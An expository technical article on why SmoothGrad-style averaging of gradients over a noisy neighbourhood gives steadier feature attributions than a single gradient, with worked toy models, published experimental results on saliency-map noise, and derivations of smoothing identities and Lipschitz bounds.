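# Why sampling around an input gives steadier explanations than a single gradient

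## What are the two ways of explaining a single prediction?

Feature attribution is a family of methods for explaining one output of a machine-learning model. The model takes an input with many features, such as the pixels of a photograph or the entries on a loan application, and returns a number, such as a score for the class "cat". An attribution gives each feature a score for how much it matters to that prediction. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) distinguish attribution from interpretability, which they treat as a property of the model itself, namely how well a person can predict or audit its behaviour from its structure alone. Attribution is a narrower task because it explains a single output without changing the model.

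The two broad approaches are to take the gradient at the input or to summarise what the model does at many points sampled nearby. The gradient is the list of rates at which the output changes as each feature changes by a tiny amount. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) introduced the sampling method of the same name, which averages the gradients at noisy copies of the input. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed LIME, which fits a simple weighted model to the outputs at perturbed copies of the input and uses its coefficients as the attributions.

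We can also group these methods by the access they need to the model. SmoothGrad needs the model's gradients, while LIME needs only its outputs. *EXPLAINREDUCE* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) groups them this way, putting plain and smoothed gradients together and LIME separately. But whether a method uses one point or many matters more for how steady its explanations are.

### The gradient as an attribution

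The gradient can be used as an attribution because of how linear models work. If a class score is S(I) = w·I + b, where I is the image written as a list of pixel values, then the size of each weight in w measures how much the matching pixel matters. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied this idea to deep image classifiers, whose scores are far from linear. Near a particular image, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates the score with a linear function. The weights of that function are the derivatives of the score with respect to each pixel at that image, which together make up the gradient.

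In an example from *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023), raising one colour value of one pixel from 232 to 233 lowers the score for "cat" from 96.5% to 96.4%. The rate of change for that value is roughly minus 0.1 percentage points per step. Repeating the test for every pixel would take a separate run of the model each time. Backpropagation, the algorithm that also computes gradients during training, gives all the rates in one forward and one backward pass, so the gradient takes about as little computation as an attribution can.

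People usually view an image's attributions as a saliency map, in which each pixel's shade shows its attribution. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute rate among a pixel's three colour channels, so their maps show the strength of a pixel's influence but not its sign. To locate an object, they used the brightest pixels to seed a colour-based segmentation and drew a box around the result. This method had a top-5 error of 46.4% in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. The winning entry had an error of 29.9%, but unlike theirs, it was trained on labelled positions. The gradient therefore carries information about where an object is, although the segmentation step also contributed to the result.

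### ReLU networks and their kinks

Image classifiers of this kind typically contain rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes max(0, z), so it passes a positive z on unchanged and outputs zero otherwise. If the other parts of the network are linear, the class score is piecewise linear. The input space divides into regions, and within each region the same units are on, the score is linear and the gradient is constant. Where two regions meet, the score is continuous but its gradient jumps. This happens because each ReLU contributes a factor to the backward pass that Simonyan and colleagues write out, and that factor switches between 0 and 1 when the ReLU's input changes sign.

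A model with two features and a single ReLU is enough to show the effect:

f = 3·x1 + max(0, x2 − 1)

At the input (1, 0.9) the ReLU is off, the output is 3.0 and the gradient is (3, 0). At (1, 1.1) the ReLU is on, the output is 3.1 and the gradient is (3, 1). The output changes by only about three per cent between the two inputs, but the attribution of x2 rises from 0 to 1. Both gradients are correct, yet someone who saw only the first would conclude that x2 is irrelevant, while someone who saw only the second would conclude that it has a third of the influence of x1.

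### A neighbourhood and its width

A neighbourhood is the distribution of inputs around the explained input from which the samples come. For continuous features it is usually Gaussian, which means adding independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ to each feature. The width of the neighbourhood is σ. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) calls the Gaussian neighbourhood a standard choice in practice.

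In the two-feature model with σ = 0.5, averaging the gradient over the neighbourhood leaves the x1 entry at 3, because every noisy copy has the same rate for x1. For x2, the rate is 1 at copies that land above the kink and 0 at all others, so the average is the probability of landing above it. This probability is Φ((x2 − 1)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

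| x2 (with x1 = 1) | Output | Gradient for x2 | Average gradient for x2, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 3.0 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 1.1 | 3.1 | 1 | 0.58 |
| 1.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 0.84 |

Between 0.9 and 1.1, the jump from 0 to 1 has become a gentle change from 0.42 to 0.58. The drawback appears in the top row, where the averaged attribution at x2 = 0.5 is 0.16, even though raising x2 by up to half a unit or lowering it by any amount does not change the output.

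The original version of LIME for images samples the neighbourhood by greying out whole patches of the picture instead of adding Gaussian noise to pixels. The σ in LIME's formula sets how quickly distant samples lose weight in the fit, so it differs from the σ of Gaussian noise.

### Three things called noise

Writers on this subject use "noise" to mean at least three different things, and much confusion about what averaging achieves comes from treating them as the same.

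Gradient fluctuation is rapid change in the gradient between nearly identical inputs, such as the jump at the kink. It is a deterministic property of the model, so computing the gradient at (1, 0.9) always gives (3, 0).

Sampling error is the variation between runs of a method caused by drawing different random samples. Agarwal and colleagues show it in their notation by writing the explanation from a finite set of samples separately from the expected explanation, which infinitely many samples would give. The 0.42 in the table is an expected value. With 50 noisy copies, the result would vary around it with a standard deviation of about 0.07, so one run might return 0.36 and the next 0.48. With ten copies, the standard deviation is about 0.16, as large as the gap between the values at 0.9 and 1.1.

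Smilkov and colleagues describe saliency maps of the raw gradient as "visually noisy", with bright pixels that seem, to a human eye, to be in random places. One possible explanation they give is that the maps are accurate and these scattered pixels really are central to the network's decision.

Reducing one of these need not reduce the others. Suppose a classifier is purely linear and its weights form a speckled pattern. Its gradient is the same at every input, so there is no fluctuation to remove. Averaging over any number of noisy copies returns the same weights, and the saliency map is still speckled. The map's appearance can also change while the gradient stays the same. Smilkov and colleagues report that a few pixels tend to have far higher gradients than the rest, and that the map may come out almost entirely black unless one caps these values, for instance at the 99th percentile. Capping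 makes the map much more legible but does not affect how the gradient varies between neighbouring inputs.

Taking more samples does not remove fluctuation if the width is too small. With σ = 0.01, even infinitely many copies around (1, 0.9) and (1, 1.1) give averages of 0 and 1 for x2, because almost none of them cross the kink. Averaging also introduces sampling error, which the plain gradient does not have. A user who averages over only a handful of copies therefore replaces one kind of unsteadiness with another.

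### Fidelity and stability

One standard for judging an attribution is fidelity, which is how closely the explanation matches the model's behaviour over a stated neighbourhood. Fidelity is easiest to define for a surrogate, a simple model, usually linear, that approximates the original model near one input. *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* (2020) describes local explanations in these terms and leaves open the choice of both the class of simple models and the neighbourhood. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) measures fidelity by drawing points from a region around the input and finding the share at which the surrogate's and model's outputs differ. For numerical outputs, one can use the mean squared difference instead.

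For the two-feature model at (1, 0.9), the width of the neighbourhood determines which surrogate has the smaller squared difference from the model. The gradient gives the surrogate 3·x1, which does not depend on x2. This surrogate equals the model exactly as long as x2 stays below 1, and a surrogate with a slope of 0.42 for x2 is wrong there. Over the neighbourhood with σ = 0.5, however, the gradient's surrogate has a mean squared error of about 0.090, compared with about 0.022 for the surrogate with slope 0.42 and the best constant.

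Mucsányi and colleagues stress that the gradient is faithful to an infinitesimal neighbourhood, as a plain fact about derivatives, but they doubt that anyone needs such an explanation. They find it artificial to ask why a network made its prediction for this input and not for an infinitesimally different one. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, connect the two approaches by showing that SmoothGrad becomes the gradient as its noise level σ shrinks to zero. They also prove that for any surrogate that fits well in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its worst error is at least as large as the distance between the model and the class of simple models. Unless the model itself belongs to that class, we have to specify a neighbourhood before we can decide which explanation is more faithful.

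The gradient and the sampled explanation answer different questions. The gradient measures how the output at (1, 0.9) responds to a tiny change in x2, and here it is zero. The sampled explanation measures the average response to x2 across inputs within roughly half a unit, which is a rise of 0.42 per unit. Someone deciding what to do about x2 in practice, where changes come in visible steps, will usually care more about the second figure, although neither figure reveals the threshold at 1. Even once the neighbourhood is fixed, fidelity doesn't determine a single explanation. Seppäläinen and colleagues point out that many different local surrogates can fit the same item about equally well.

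Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly or when someone runs the method again. The usual measure for input changes is a Lipschitz constant, which here is an upper limit on how much the attributions can change per unit of change in the input. The gradient of the two-feature model has no such limit. Between x2 = 0.999 and x2 = 1.001, its second entry changes at a rate of 500 per unit, and this rate grows without bound as the two points move closer together. For the average with σ = 0.5, the rate never exceeds 0.8. The gradient is more stable across repeated runs, however, because it is exactly reproducible and a sampled average is not.

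Neither standard is enough alone. A method that returned (3, 1) for every input would be perfectly stable but would not depend on the input. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, argue that an explanation can be both faithful and stable and still be trivial. They also ask whether it narrows down what the model could be, and they prove that, by their definition, a gradient at one point does not if all one knows about the model is that it is differentiable. The two-feature model has a kink, so the theorem does not cover it, but it illustrates the difficulty. A second model that computes 3·x1 and ignores x2 has the same output and gradient at (1, 0.9), but averaging with σ = 0.5 gives x2 an attribution of 0.42 in the first model and 0 in the second.

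## Why is the gradient at a single point noisy?

Researchers have proposed four explanations for the scattered bright pixels in saliency maps of the raw gradient:

- The gradient may fluctuate over distances too small to matter.
- The class score may have flattened out around the input (saturation), which leaves important features with small rates of change.
- Features that have nothing to do with the class may pass through the network's ReLUs and receive a gradient on the way back.
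- The map may be accurate, because the network really does depend on those scattered pixels.

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, complained that several attribution methods relied on such explanations for the noise although nobody had rigorously tested them. More than one explanation may be right, even for the same map. Which cause dominates matters because averaging over a neighbourhood reduces the noise from some causes much better than from others.

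### Fluctuation over invisible distances

Smilkov and colleagues proposed that the gradient is noisy because it fluctuates over small changes in the input, and they supported this with a plot of the gradient along a short line. They took an image x, drew one sample of Gaussian noise, ε, with standard deviation 0.01, and followed the straight line from x to x + ε. At each point, they computed the derivatives of the class score with respect to the red, green and blue values of a single pixel. They divided each derivative by the largest entry in the gradient at that point to check whether any changes were large compared with the rest of the map. All three derivatives changed sharply along the line, even though the images at its two ends look the same to a person and the network classified every image between them correctly.

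Kinks like those in the two-feature model can produce this behaviour, and a deep network has a great many of them. Small changes to many pixels also add up to a large step. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values. If those values run from 0 to 1, noise of 0.01 in each adds up to a step of length 3.9, while changing one value from 0 to 1 is a step of length 1. A change that nobody can see may therefore carry the input across many kinks.

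The change a derivative produces in the output is proportional to the distance over which the derivative holds. Suppose the derivative for some pixel switches between +1 and −1 every 0.001 units. The map will show a strong positive or strong negative influence depending on where the input falls, but changing that pixel never moves the output by more than 0.001. Averaging the derivative over a much wider neighbourhood gives a value near zero, which better describes the pixel's effect at any visible scale. If such fluctuations are the main cause of the scatter in the map, averaging should help, and Smilkov and colleagues designed SmoothGrad for this case.

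The plot is weak evidence, however, because it covers only one pixel of one image in one random direction. Smilkov and colleagues call their explanation a conjecture and accept that SmoothGrad might work for another reason, such as noise affecting different textures differently. They also found that the method had the most effect when the object was against a uniform background. Fluctuation in the gradient alone does not obviously predict this.

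### Shattered gradients

Theory gives a reason to expect gradients to fluctuate in deep networks. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) examines how similar a network's gradients are at two different inputs when its weights are still random. The paper's aim was to explain why very deep networks are hard to train, but its results also apply to the gradient with respect to the input.

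Balduzzi and colleagues treat the gradient as a sum over paths from the input to the output, each passing through one unit per layer. A path is open when all its units are on, and each open path contributes the product of its weights. The weights are random and independent with mean zero, so the contributions of different paths are uncorrelated. The covariance between the gradients at two inputs therefore depends only on the paths that are open at both. The paper assumes that in each layer half of the units are on for each input and a quarter are on for both. Each layer then halves the proportion of open paths that the two inputs share, so after L layers the correlation between the gradients is 1/2^L.

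A residual network has skip connections, which add a layer's input, unchanged, to its output. The skip connection passes on the whole of the covariance and the ReLU branch adds half as much again, so each layer multiplies the covariance by 3/2. It also multiplies the variance by 2. The correlation falls by a factor of 3/4 per layer instead of 1/2, which makes a large difference after a few layers:

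| Layers | Plain network, 1/2^L | Residual network, (3/4)^L |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.06 |
| 24 | 0.00000006 | 0.001 |

The correlation in the residual column still decays exponentially with depth. Practical residual networks also use batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activity over a batch of inputs, and some multiply the ReLU branch by a small factor β. With both, the correlation falls only in proportion to 1/(β√L), where L is the number of layers. For 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues calculate a correlation of 0.7 with β = 0.1 and 0.1 with β = 1. In a plain 100-layer network, the correlation is indistinguishable from zero.

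These formulas describe typical pairs of inputs, not the closest ones. Two inputs that switch on exactly the same units share every path and have the same gradient, however deep the network is. The evidence about nearby inputs comes from a small experiment in the same work, in which Balduzzi and colleagues built networks with a single input, a single output and 200 ReLUs per layer. They computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced points between −2 and 2, about 0.016 apart. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually, like Brownian motion, so neighbouring points had similar values. With 24 layers it looked like white noise, where knowing one value doesn't help predict the next. A 50-layer residual network fell in between. They found a similar pattern in convolutional networks given images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Without skip connections, the gradients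 at different images lost their common structure much faster as depth increased.

All of this analysis applies to networks at initialisation. Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training but leave its effect at that stage as an open problem. The theory therefore shows that a deep ReLU network starts with badly fluctuating gradients, but not how much of the fluctuation remains in the trained classifiers that people explain.

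Averaging gradients is useful only if they have a component in common. If the gradients in a neighbourhood were uncorrelated and centred on zero, the average of 50 of them would have about 14% of the spread of a single gradient, but it would still be noise and would explain the input no better. Balduzzi and colleagues make the same point about averaging over batches of training data, which they compare to integrating over white noise.

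### What trained networks show

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured how grainy the saliency maps of trained networks are. They split each map into patterns ranging from coarse to fine and averaged the patterns' frequencies, weighting each by the pattern's strength. A higher value of this measure, the expected frequency, means a grainier map. They averaged it over 1,000 images. Some of the networks were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and others on Imagenette, a small subset of it.

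| Network | Trained on | Raw gradient | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, ReLU | Imagenette | 0.390 | 0.286 |
| Same design, smoothed ReLU | Imagenette | 0.202 | 0.196 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.263 | 0.247 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 0.222 | 0.221 |
| ViT-B/16, ReLU | Imagenette | 0.239 | 0.239 |
| ViT-B/16, GELU | Imagenette | 0.248 | 0.248 |

The first two rows are the best evidence that kinks matter after training. The networks have the same design, except that the second replaces max(0, z) with a smooth curve, and its expected frequency is lower by almost half. SmoothGrad lowers the first network's value by 27% and the second's by only 3%, so averaging removes much more grain when the network has sharp kinks. When Mehrpanah and colleagues trained for longer, without the accuracy limit that kept their networks comparable, the sharper activations still gave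 grainier maps, although the trend was less clear.

Vision transformers behave differently, in that SmoothGrad barely changes their expected frequency. A transformer such as ViT-B/16 cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and processes them as a sequence. It normally uses GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, so its gradient has no jumps of the kind in the two-feature model. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained one version with GELU and one with ReLU from scratch, and SmoothGrad left the expected frequency of both unchanged. The ReLU version had the slightly lower expected frequency, the opposite of what their theory predicts. They conclude that the transformer's architecture has more influence here than its activation function.

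In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) noticed a patchwork in their maps from ViT-B/16, which they attribute to the step that turns each image patch into a single token. Their maps show the gradient of a score for how much a training image influenced a prediction, not of a class score. But any gradient with respect to the pixels passes back through the patch-to-token step, so some of the texture in a transformer's map probably comes from the patches.

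Expected frequency compares neighbouring pixels within one map, which limits its value as evidence of how the gradient fluctuates between inputs. A transformer's gradient could change completely between two nearly identical images while both maps had the same grain. Balduzzi and colleagues compared gradients at different inputs, and this difference in method may be part of why the two works disagree about architecture. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that depth had little effect on the grain and skip connections only a slight effect, while the theory of shattered gradients gives both a large role. They also found that batch normalisation made maps much grainier. For plain networks at least, this fits Balduzzi and colleagues' observation that without batch normalisation the units of a deep network increasingly respond alike to different inputs. Mehrpanah and colleagues leave the disagreement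 about skip connections to future research.

### Saturation

A very important feature can still have a small derivative. For example, suppose a model has one feature, x, and outputs min(x, 1). The output rises with x until it reaches 1, then stays there. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, but lowering x to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. Similarly, an image may contain so much evidence for "cat" that slightly altering the ears doesn't change the classifier's score.

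Saturation can explain why the object fails to stand out in a saliency map, but it does not by itself explain bright pixels in the background. It may make those pixels more visible, though, because people scale the map by its largest values. When the object's gradient is small, background gradients look bright by comparison.

Averaging helps only if the neighbourhood includes points where the function still slopes. For min(x, 1) at x = 2, where the gradient is zero, averaging with σ = 0.5 gives 0.02, which is hardly better. With σ = 2 it gives 0.31, while the average slope between 0 and 2 is 0.5. Random noise is also an inefficient way to find the slope in an image, because it changes every pixel independently and rarely removes something like an ear. Other methods address saturation more directly. Integrated Gradients, for example, adds up gradients along a path from a reference input, such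 as a black image, to the actual one.

*Beyond Local Linearity* (Szymkowiak, Pałubicki and Adamczewski, 2026) tests how far the gradient's prediction holds in modern image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numerical features. The researchers moved each image in 2,048 random directions, at 17 distances between 0.01 and 100, and measured how far the features moved. They then divided the average squared movement by the value that the encoder's derivatives at the original image predict. A ratio of 1 means the local linear description still gives the right size of response.

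In every trained encoder, including the convolutional ConvNeXt-Tiny and the transformer ViT-S/16, the ratio stayed near 1 at the smallest distances, rose above 1 to a peak and then fell. Changes in the gradient's direction alone cannot explain the rise. If the derivatives kept the same size and only changed direction from place to place, their effects would partly cancel and the features would move less than predicted. A ratio above 1 means that the encoder is, on average, more sensitive along the path away from the image than at the image itself. Gradients at ordinary images therefore understate the response to somewhat larger changes, as they would under saturation.

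The match with saturation is only partial. The ratio also rose in untrained copies of ResNet-50 and ViT-S/16, but without a peak, so training is not the only cause of understatement. Training added the peak and the fall after it. Neither appeared in a network that Szymkowiak and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with shuffled labels, although it had memorised enough to reach 89.5% accuracy on its training images, with only chance accuracy on new ones. Their measure also combines all features and all directions, so it cannot show that any particular important pixel has a small derivative in the class score, which is what the saturation explanation claims.

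### Irrelevant features that pass through

Kim and colleagues proposed that saliency maps are noisy because networks do not filter out irrelevant features. In a ReLU network, a pixel can have a nonzero gradient only if at least one chain of active units connects it to the output. If a network discarded background features early, no such chain would reach the background pixels, and they would be dark in the map. If the network instead passes background features to later layers, the background pixels receive a gradient even when they have little to do with the decision.

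In their first test, they filled a 10 by 10 square in the upper left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image with the same patch of random values. Because the patch was identical in every image, it carried no information about the class. A convolutional network trained on these images reached a test accuracy of 73.1%, compared with 74.6% for one trained on the original images. The first network's saliency maps were consistently nonzero on the patch across the test images.

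Kim and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can be untruthful, but the experiment shows only that a bright pixel need not be informative about the class. The patch never varied during training, so nothing pushed the network to become insensitive to it. Convolutional filters also apply the same weights at every position, so filters learned from the rest of the picture respond to the corner as well. Changing the patch would therefore probably change the score, and the gradient correctly reflects that. Anyone who reads the map as a picture of the evidence for "cat" will still be misled.

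The second test compared object and background features inside the network. Kim and colleagues took 100 correctly classified images, ten from each class, and marked the object in each. They then blocked either object or background activations at intermediate layers, a few more at a time in random order, and averaged the results over 50 trials. At each stage they recorded the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other nine. Blocking object features reduced the margin more than blocking background features did. Yet the network seemed to keep or drop both kinds of activation at similar rates. They judged this by eye and left counting to a later study, so the claim that networks fail to filter by relevance has weaker support than the claim that the background matters less.

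A small, irrelevant gradient near the output can become a bright pixel at the input. In Inception v4, a larger classifier, the background received relatively little gradient in the layers near the output, but its share grew as the backward pass multiplied the gradient by the weights of each earlier layer.

Averaging does little about this cause of noise. If a unit that carries background information stays on throughout the neighbourhood, it contributes the same gradient to every noisy copy, and the average keeps it in full. The average also keeps the full gradient for x1 in the two-feature model, and would do so even if x1 were irrelevant to the task. Only units that switch on and off within the neighbourhood lose some of their influence. The patch experiment supports this, since Kim and colleagues found that the total attribution inside the patch was still nontrivial with SmoothGrad. Their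 method, Rectified Gradient, instead blocks low-scoring units during the backward pass.

### The map as a true account

The remaining possibility is that the scatter is real. This claim has a strong and a weak version, and the evidence treats them differently.

In the strong version of this explanation, the scattered pixels are central to how the network reaches its decision. Smilkov and colleagues raise this possibility without endorsing it. Kim and colleagues' blocking experiment is evidence against it, at least for a small CIFAR-10 classifier, because the network's margin depended more on the object than on the background, where much of the scatter lies. The experiment doesn't settle whether individual scattered pixels are central, because it blocked activations inside the network rather than the bright pixels of the map.

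The weak version holds only that the network's output varies sharply with fine detail, whether or not the decision rests on it. Mehrpanah and colleagues defend this view by arguing mathematically that for data such as images, where neighbouring features are strongly correlated, the amount of fine-grained variation in the gradient reflects how sharply the network's function changes. Their proof relies on simplifying assumptions, including approximating the network with a kernel method, a simpler model that compares inputs by similarity. They also found that networks with smoother activations reached lower validation accuracy even after long training, which they interpret as a result of giving up fine detail. However, smoother activations may just be harder to train, as Mehrpanah and colleagues note that ReLU networks converge faster and have better-established ways of setting the initial weights.

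The weak version is compatible with everything Smilkov and colleagues observed. The derivatives along their line were correct at every point, and the sharp changes were a property of the network. The disagreement is over whether an explanation should include such changes. Bacha and George, writing eight years after SmoothGrad, still considered it uncertain whether the noise reflects real features of the model or comes from the limits of the attribution method.

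If the map is accurate, averaging preserves a speckled pattern that stays the same throughout the neighbourhood, as it does in a linear classifier. It also removes detail that varies within the neighbourhood, so the explanation then describes a smoother function than the one the network computes. Mehrpanah and colleagues treat the change in expected frequency as a rough measure of this loss. By that measure, the 27% reduction for the small ReLU network is a departure from the model, though it would look like successful noise removal if the cause were meaningless fluctuation.

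## How does averaging gradients remove the fluctuation?

To run SmoothGrad, the user supplies the model f, the input x, the width σ and the number of copies n. The method then has four steps:

1. Draw n samples of Gaussian noise of width σ, ε1 to εn.
2. Add each sample to x to make a noisy copy.
3. Compute the gradient of f at each copy by backpropagation.
4. Average the n gradients, feature by feature.

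Writing ∇f for the gradient, the formula is:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · [∇f(x + ε1) + … + ∇f(x + εn)]

With 50 copies, this takes about 50 times as much computation as the plain gradient. Smilkov and colleagues use random samples because computing the exact average over a neighbourhood with so many dimensions is intractable. According to *AdaptGrad* (2024), σ determines the value that the average approaches, and n determines how close it gets. That value is the expected gradient, E[∇f(x + ε)], where E is the average over all possible noise.

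### The gradient of a smoothed model

The expected value of SmoothGrad is itself a gradient, but of a different model. Let f_σ be the smoothed model, whose output at x is the average output of f over the neighbourhood, E[f(x + ε)]. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) introduces this kind of average as a general way to smooth a function. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, prove that

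∇f_σ(x) = E[∇f(x + ε)]

So apart from sampling error, running SmoothGrad on a model gives the plain gradient of its smoothed version.

To see why, move x by a small amount h along one feature. Every noisy copy moves by h too, so the change in the average output is the average of the changes at the copies:

[f_σ(x + h) − f_σ(x)] / h = E[ (f(x + h + ε) − f(x + ε)) / h ]

This equation is exact for any h. As h approaches zero, the left side becomes the derivative of the smoothed model, and the ratio inside the average becomes the derivative of f at a noisy copy of the input.

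In the two-feature model, 3·x1 + max(0, x2 − 1), smoothing with σ = 0.5 rounds off the kink. The smoothed output is 3.15 at (1, 0.9) and 3.25 at (1, 1.1), compared with 3.0 and 3.1 for the original. The smoothed slope for x2 is 0.42 at the first input and 0.58 at the second, which are the averaged gradients found earlier. But the smoothed output at (1, 0.9) is about 5% higher than the output the user wanted to explain.

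### When the exchange is valid

The last step of the argument exchanges a limit and an average, which is not always valid. It is valid if the model is Lipschitz, so that the ratios inside the average are bounded, and has a derivative at almost every point, so that a noisy sample has zero probability of landing where the derivative doesn't exist. A ReLU network with linear layers meets both conditions. It has finitely many linear pieces, so the slope of the steepest one bounds the ratios, and its kinks have zero volume.

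Published statements of the identity often use other conditions. *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models* (2014) calls it Bonnet's theorem and assumes a twice differentiable function, which would exclude ReLU networks. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) considers derivatives with respect to a network's weights. It finds that a standard condition for the exchange generally fails with ReLUs, but proves that the exchange still works for all weights outside a set of measure zero. Derivatives with respect to the input have no such exceptions, because Gaussian noise spreads the copies over the whole space.

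Agarwal and colleagues require only that the derivative exists almost everywhere and has a finite average, which is too weak to guarantee that the averaged gradient equals the gradient of the smoothed model. A step function that outputs 0 for negative x and 1 for positive x meets this condition. Its derivative is zero everywhere except at the step, so SmoothGrad returns zero for every noise width σ, but the smoothed model rises from 0 to 1, with a slope of 0.40/σ at the step. Decision trees and classifiers that return only a label are made of such steps, so averaging their gradients gives no information.

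Keeping noisy images within the valid range of pixel values, a common implementation detail, also breaks the identity slightly. Mucsányi and colleagues do this in their textbook account, where the range is 0 to 1. Suppose an implementation does it by clipping. For a black pixel, with value 0, about half the noisy values are negative, and clipping returns them to 0. A tiny change in the original pixel does not affect those copies, so they contribute nothing to the slope of the average output, but SmoothGrad still counts their gradients in full.

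### How a ripple disappears

A function of one feature shows how fast averaging works:

f(x) = x + 0.01·sin(500x)

The output never differs from x by more than 0.01, so a plot of it looks like a straight line. But its gradient is 1 + 5·cos(500x), which goes from −4 to 6 and back each time x increases by 0.013. Two inputs that differ by 0.006 can therefore have attributions with opposite signs.

Averaging leaves the constant 1 alone and shrinks the ripple. The average of cos(500(x + ε)) over Gaussian noise is cos(500x) multiplied by exp(−(500σ)²/2), because copies on opposite sides of the wave cancel each other. SmoothGrad's expected value is therefore

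1 + 5·exp(−(500σ)²/2)·cos(500x)

| Width σ | Size of the ripple in the gradient | Range of the averaged gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain gradient) | 5 | −4 to 6 |
| 0.001 | 4.4 | −3.4 to 5.4 |
| 0.005 | 0.22 | 0.78 to 1.22 |
| 0.01 | 0.00002 | 1.00 to 1.00 |

Because σ is squared in the exponent, the ripple shrinks abruptly as σ grows. A σ of 0.001 hardly reduces it, while a σ of 0.01, still less than one wavelength, removes nearly all of it. For any ripple of this kind, a σ of half a wavelength leaves 0.7% of the original size.

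In a model with many features, a ripple may depend on all of them at once. If it has the form sin(w·x), where the vector w holds the frequency for each feature, the factor becomes exp(−(‖w‖σ)²/2), where ‖w‖ is the length of w. A ripple with frequency 1 in a single pixel value hardly changes at σ = 0.01. If it has frequency 1 in each of the 150,000 colour values of an image, ‖w‖ is about 387, and the same noise removes more than 99.9% of the ripple. Noise too faint to see may therefore cancel fluctuation that depends on many pixels at once.

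*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) describes SmoothGrad as a combination of two filters. Frequency here means how quickly the output varies as a pixel's value changes, not how grainy a map looks. Taking the gradient multiplies the size of each ripple by its frequency, which is why a ripple of 0.01 in the output becomes one of 5 in the gradient. Averaging then suppresses the high frequencies. Together, the two filters multiply a ripple of frequency k by k·exp(−(kσ)²/2), which is largest at k = 1/σ.

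Averaging removes fluctuations that are short compared with the neighbourhood but leaves longer waves in the explanation. With σ = 0.005, for example, SmoothGrad most magnifies ripples of frequency 200, which repeat every 0.03 units. Changing σ changes which waves dominate, so two values of σ can give different maps of the same prediction.

### A limit on how fast the explanation can change

The sine example has one regular ripple, but there is also a guarantee for gradients that fluctuate in any pattern. Suppose the length of the gradient never exceeds G. Then the expected SmoothGrad explanation has a Lipschitz constant of at most

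√(2/π)·G/σ ≈ 0.80·G/σ

To derive this, write the average as an integral over every point z, with each gradient weighted by the Gaussian density p:

E[∇f(x + ε)] = ∫ ∇f(z)·p(z − x) dz

The explanation at another input, y, averages the same gradients with different weights. Subtracting one integral from the other leaves only the difference in weights, and no gradient is longer than G. The distance between the two explanations is therefore at most

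G · ∫ |p(z − x) − p(z − y)| dz

This integral measures how much the two neighbourhoods fail to overlap, from 0 if they coincide to 2 if they are completely separate. The two Gaussians differ only along the line from x to y, so the other dimensions don't affect the integral. If x and y are a distance d apart, the integral equals 4Φ(d/(2σ)) − 2. It rises fastest at d = 0, where its slope is √(2/π)/σ, which gives the bound. The bound doesn't depend on the number of features, so it is the same for a loan application with ten entries and an image with 150,000 values.

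Two other papers support the constant √(2/π). *Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Optimization* (2011) contains the same inequality for convex functions and shows that a function built from an absolute value reaches equality. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) finds that a function with values between 0 and 1 has a slope of at most 1/√(2π) after smoothing with σ = 1. The gradient in any one direction lies between −G and G, a range 2G wide, so multiplying this bound by 2G gives 2G/√(2π) = √(2/π)·G.

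The original function may even have jumps. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) gives a version of the result for any measurable function with values between 0 and 1, in which the limit depends only on the noise level. Practically every function is measurable, so the jumps in a ReLU network's gradient are not an obstacle.

Agarwal and colleagues give a smaller constant, G/(2σ), for both SmoothGrad and C-LIME, but f(x) = |x| shows that it is too small. The gradient of f is −1 for negative x and 1 for positive x, so G = 1. The averaged gradient is the probability that a noisy copy of x is above zero minus the probability that it is below, which equals 2Φ(x/σ) − 1. Its slope at x = 0 is 0.80/σ, about 60% above their limit of 0.50/σ.

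The error comes from a missing factor of two in the proof, which treats the integral of |p − q| as the total variation distance between two distributions, p and q. That distance is half the integral, and Pinsker's inequality, which the proof applies next, bounds the distance, not the integral. Restoring the factor gives a bound of G/σ, which is correct but about 25% larger than necessary. The corrected proof still shows that the explanation becomes steadier as the width grows or the gradients shrink, whatever the dimension.

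The bound describes the worst case, and averaging smooths a regular ripple much more than the bound guarantees. In the sine example, G is 6, so for σ = 0.005 the bound on how fast the averaged gradient can change is 957 per unit, while the actual maximum is 110. Doubling the width to σ = 0.01 halves the bound to 479 but reduces the actual maximum to 0.009, a factor of more than 10,000.

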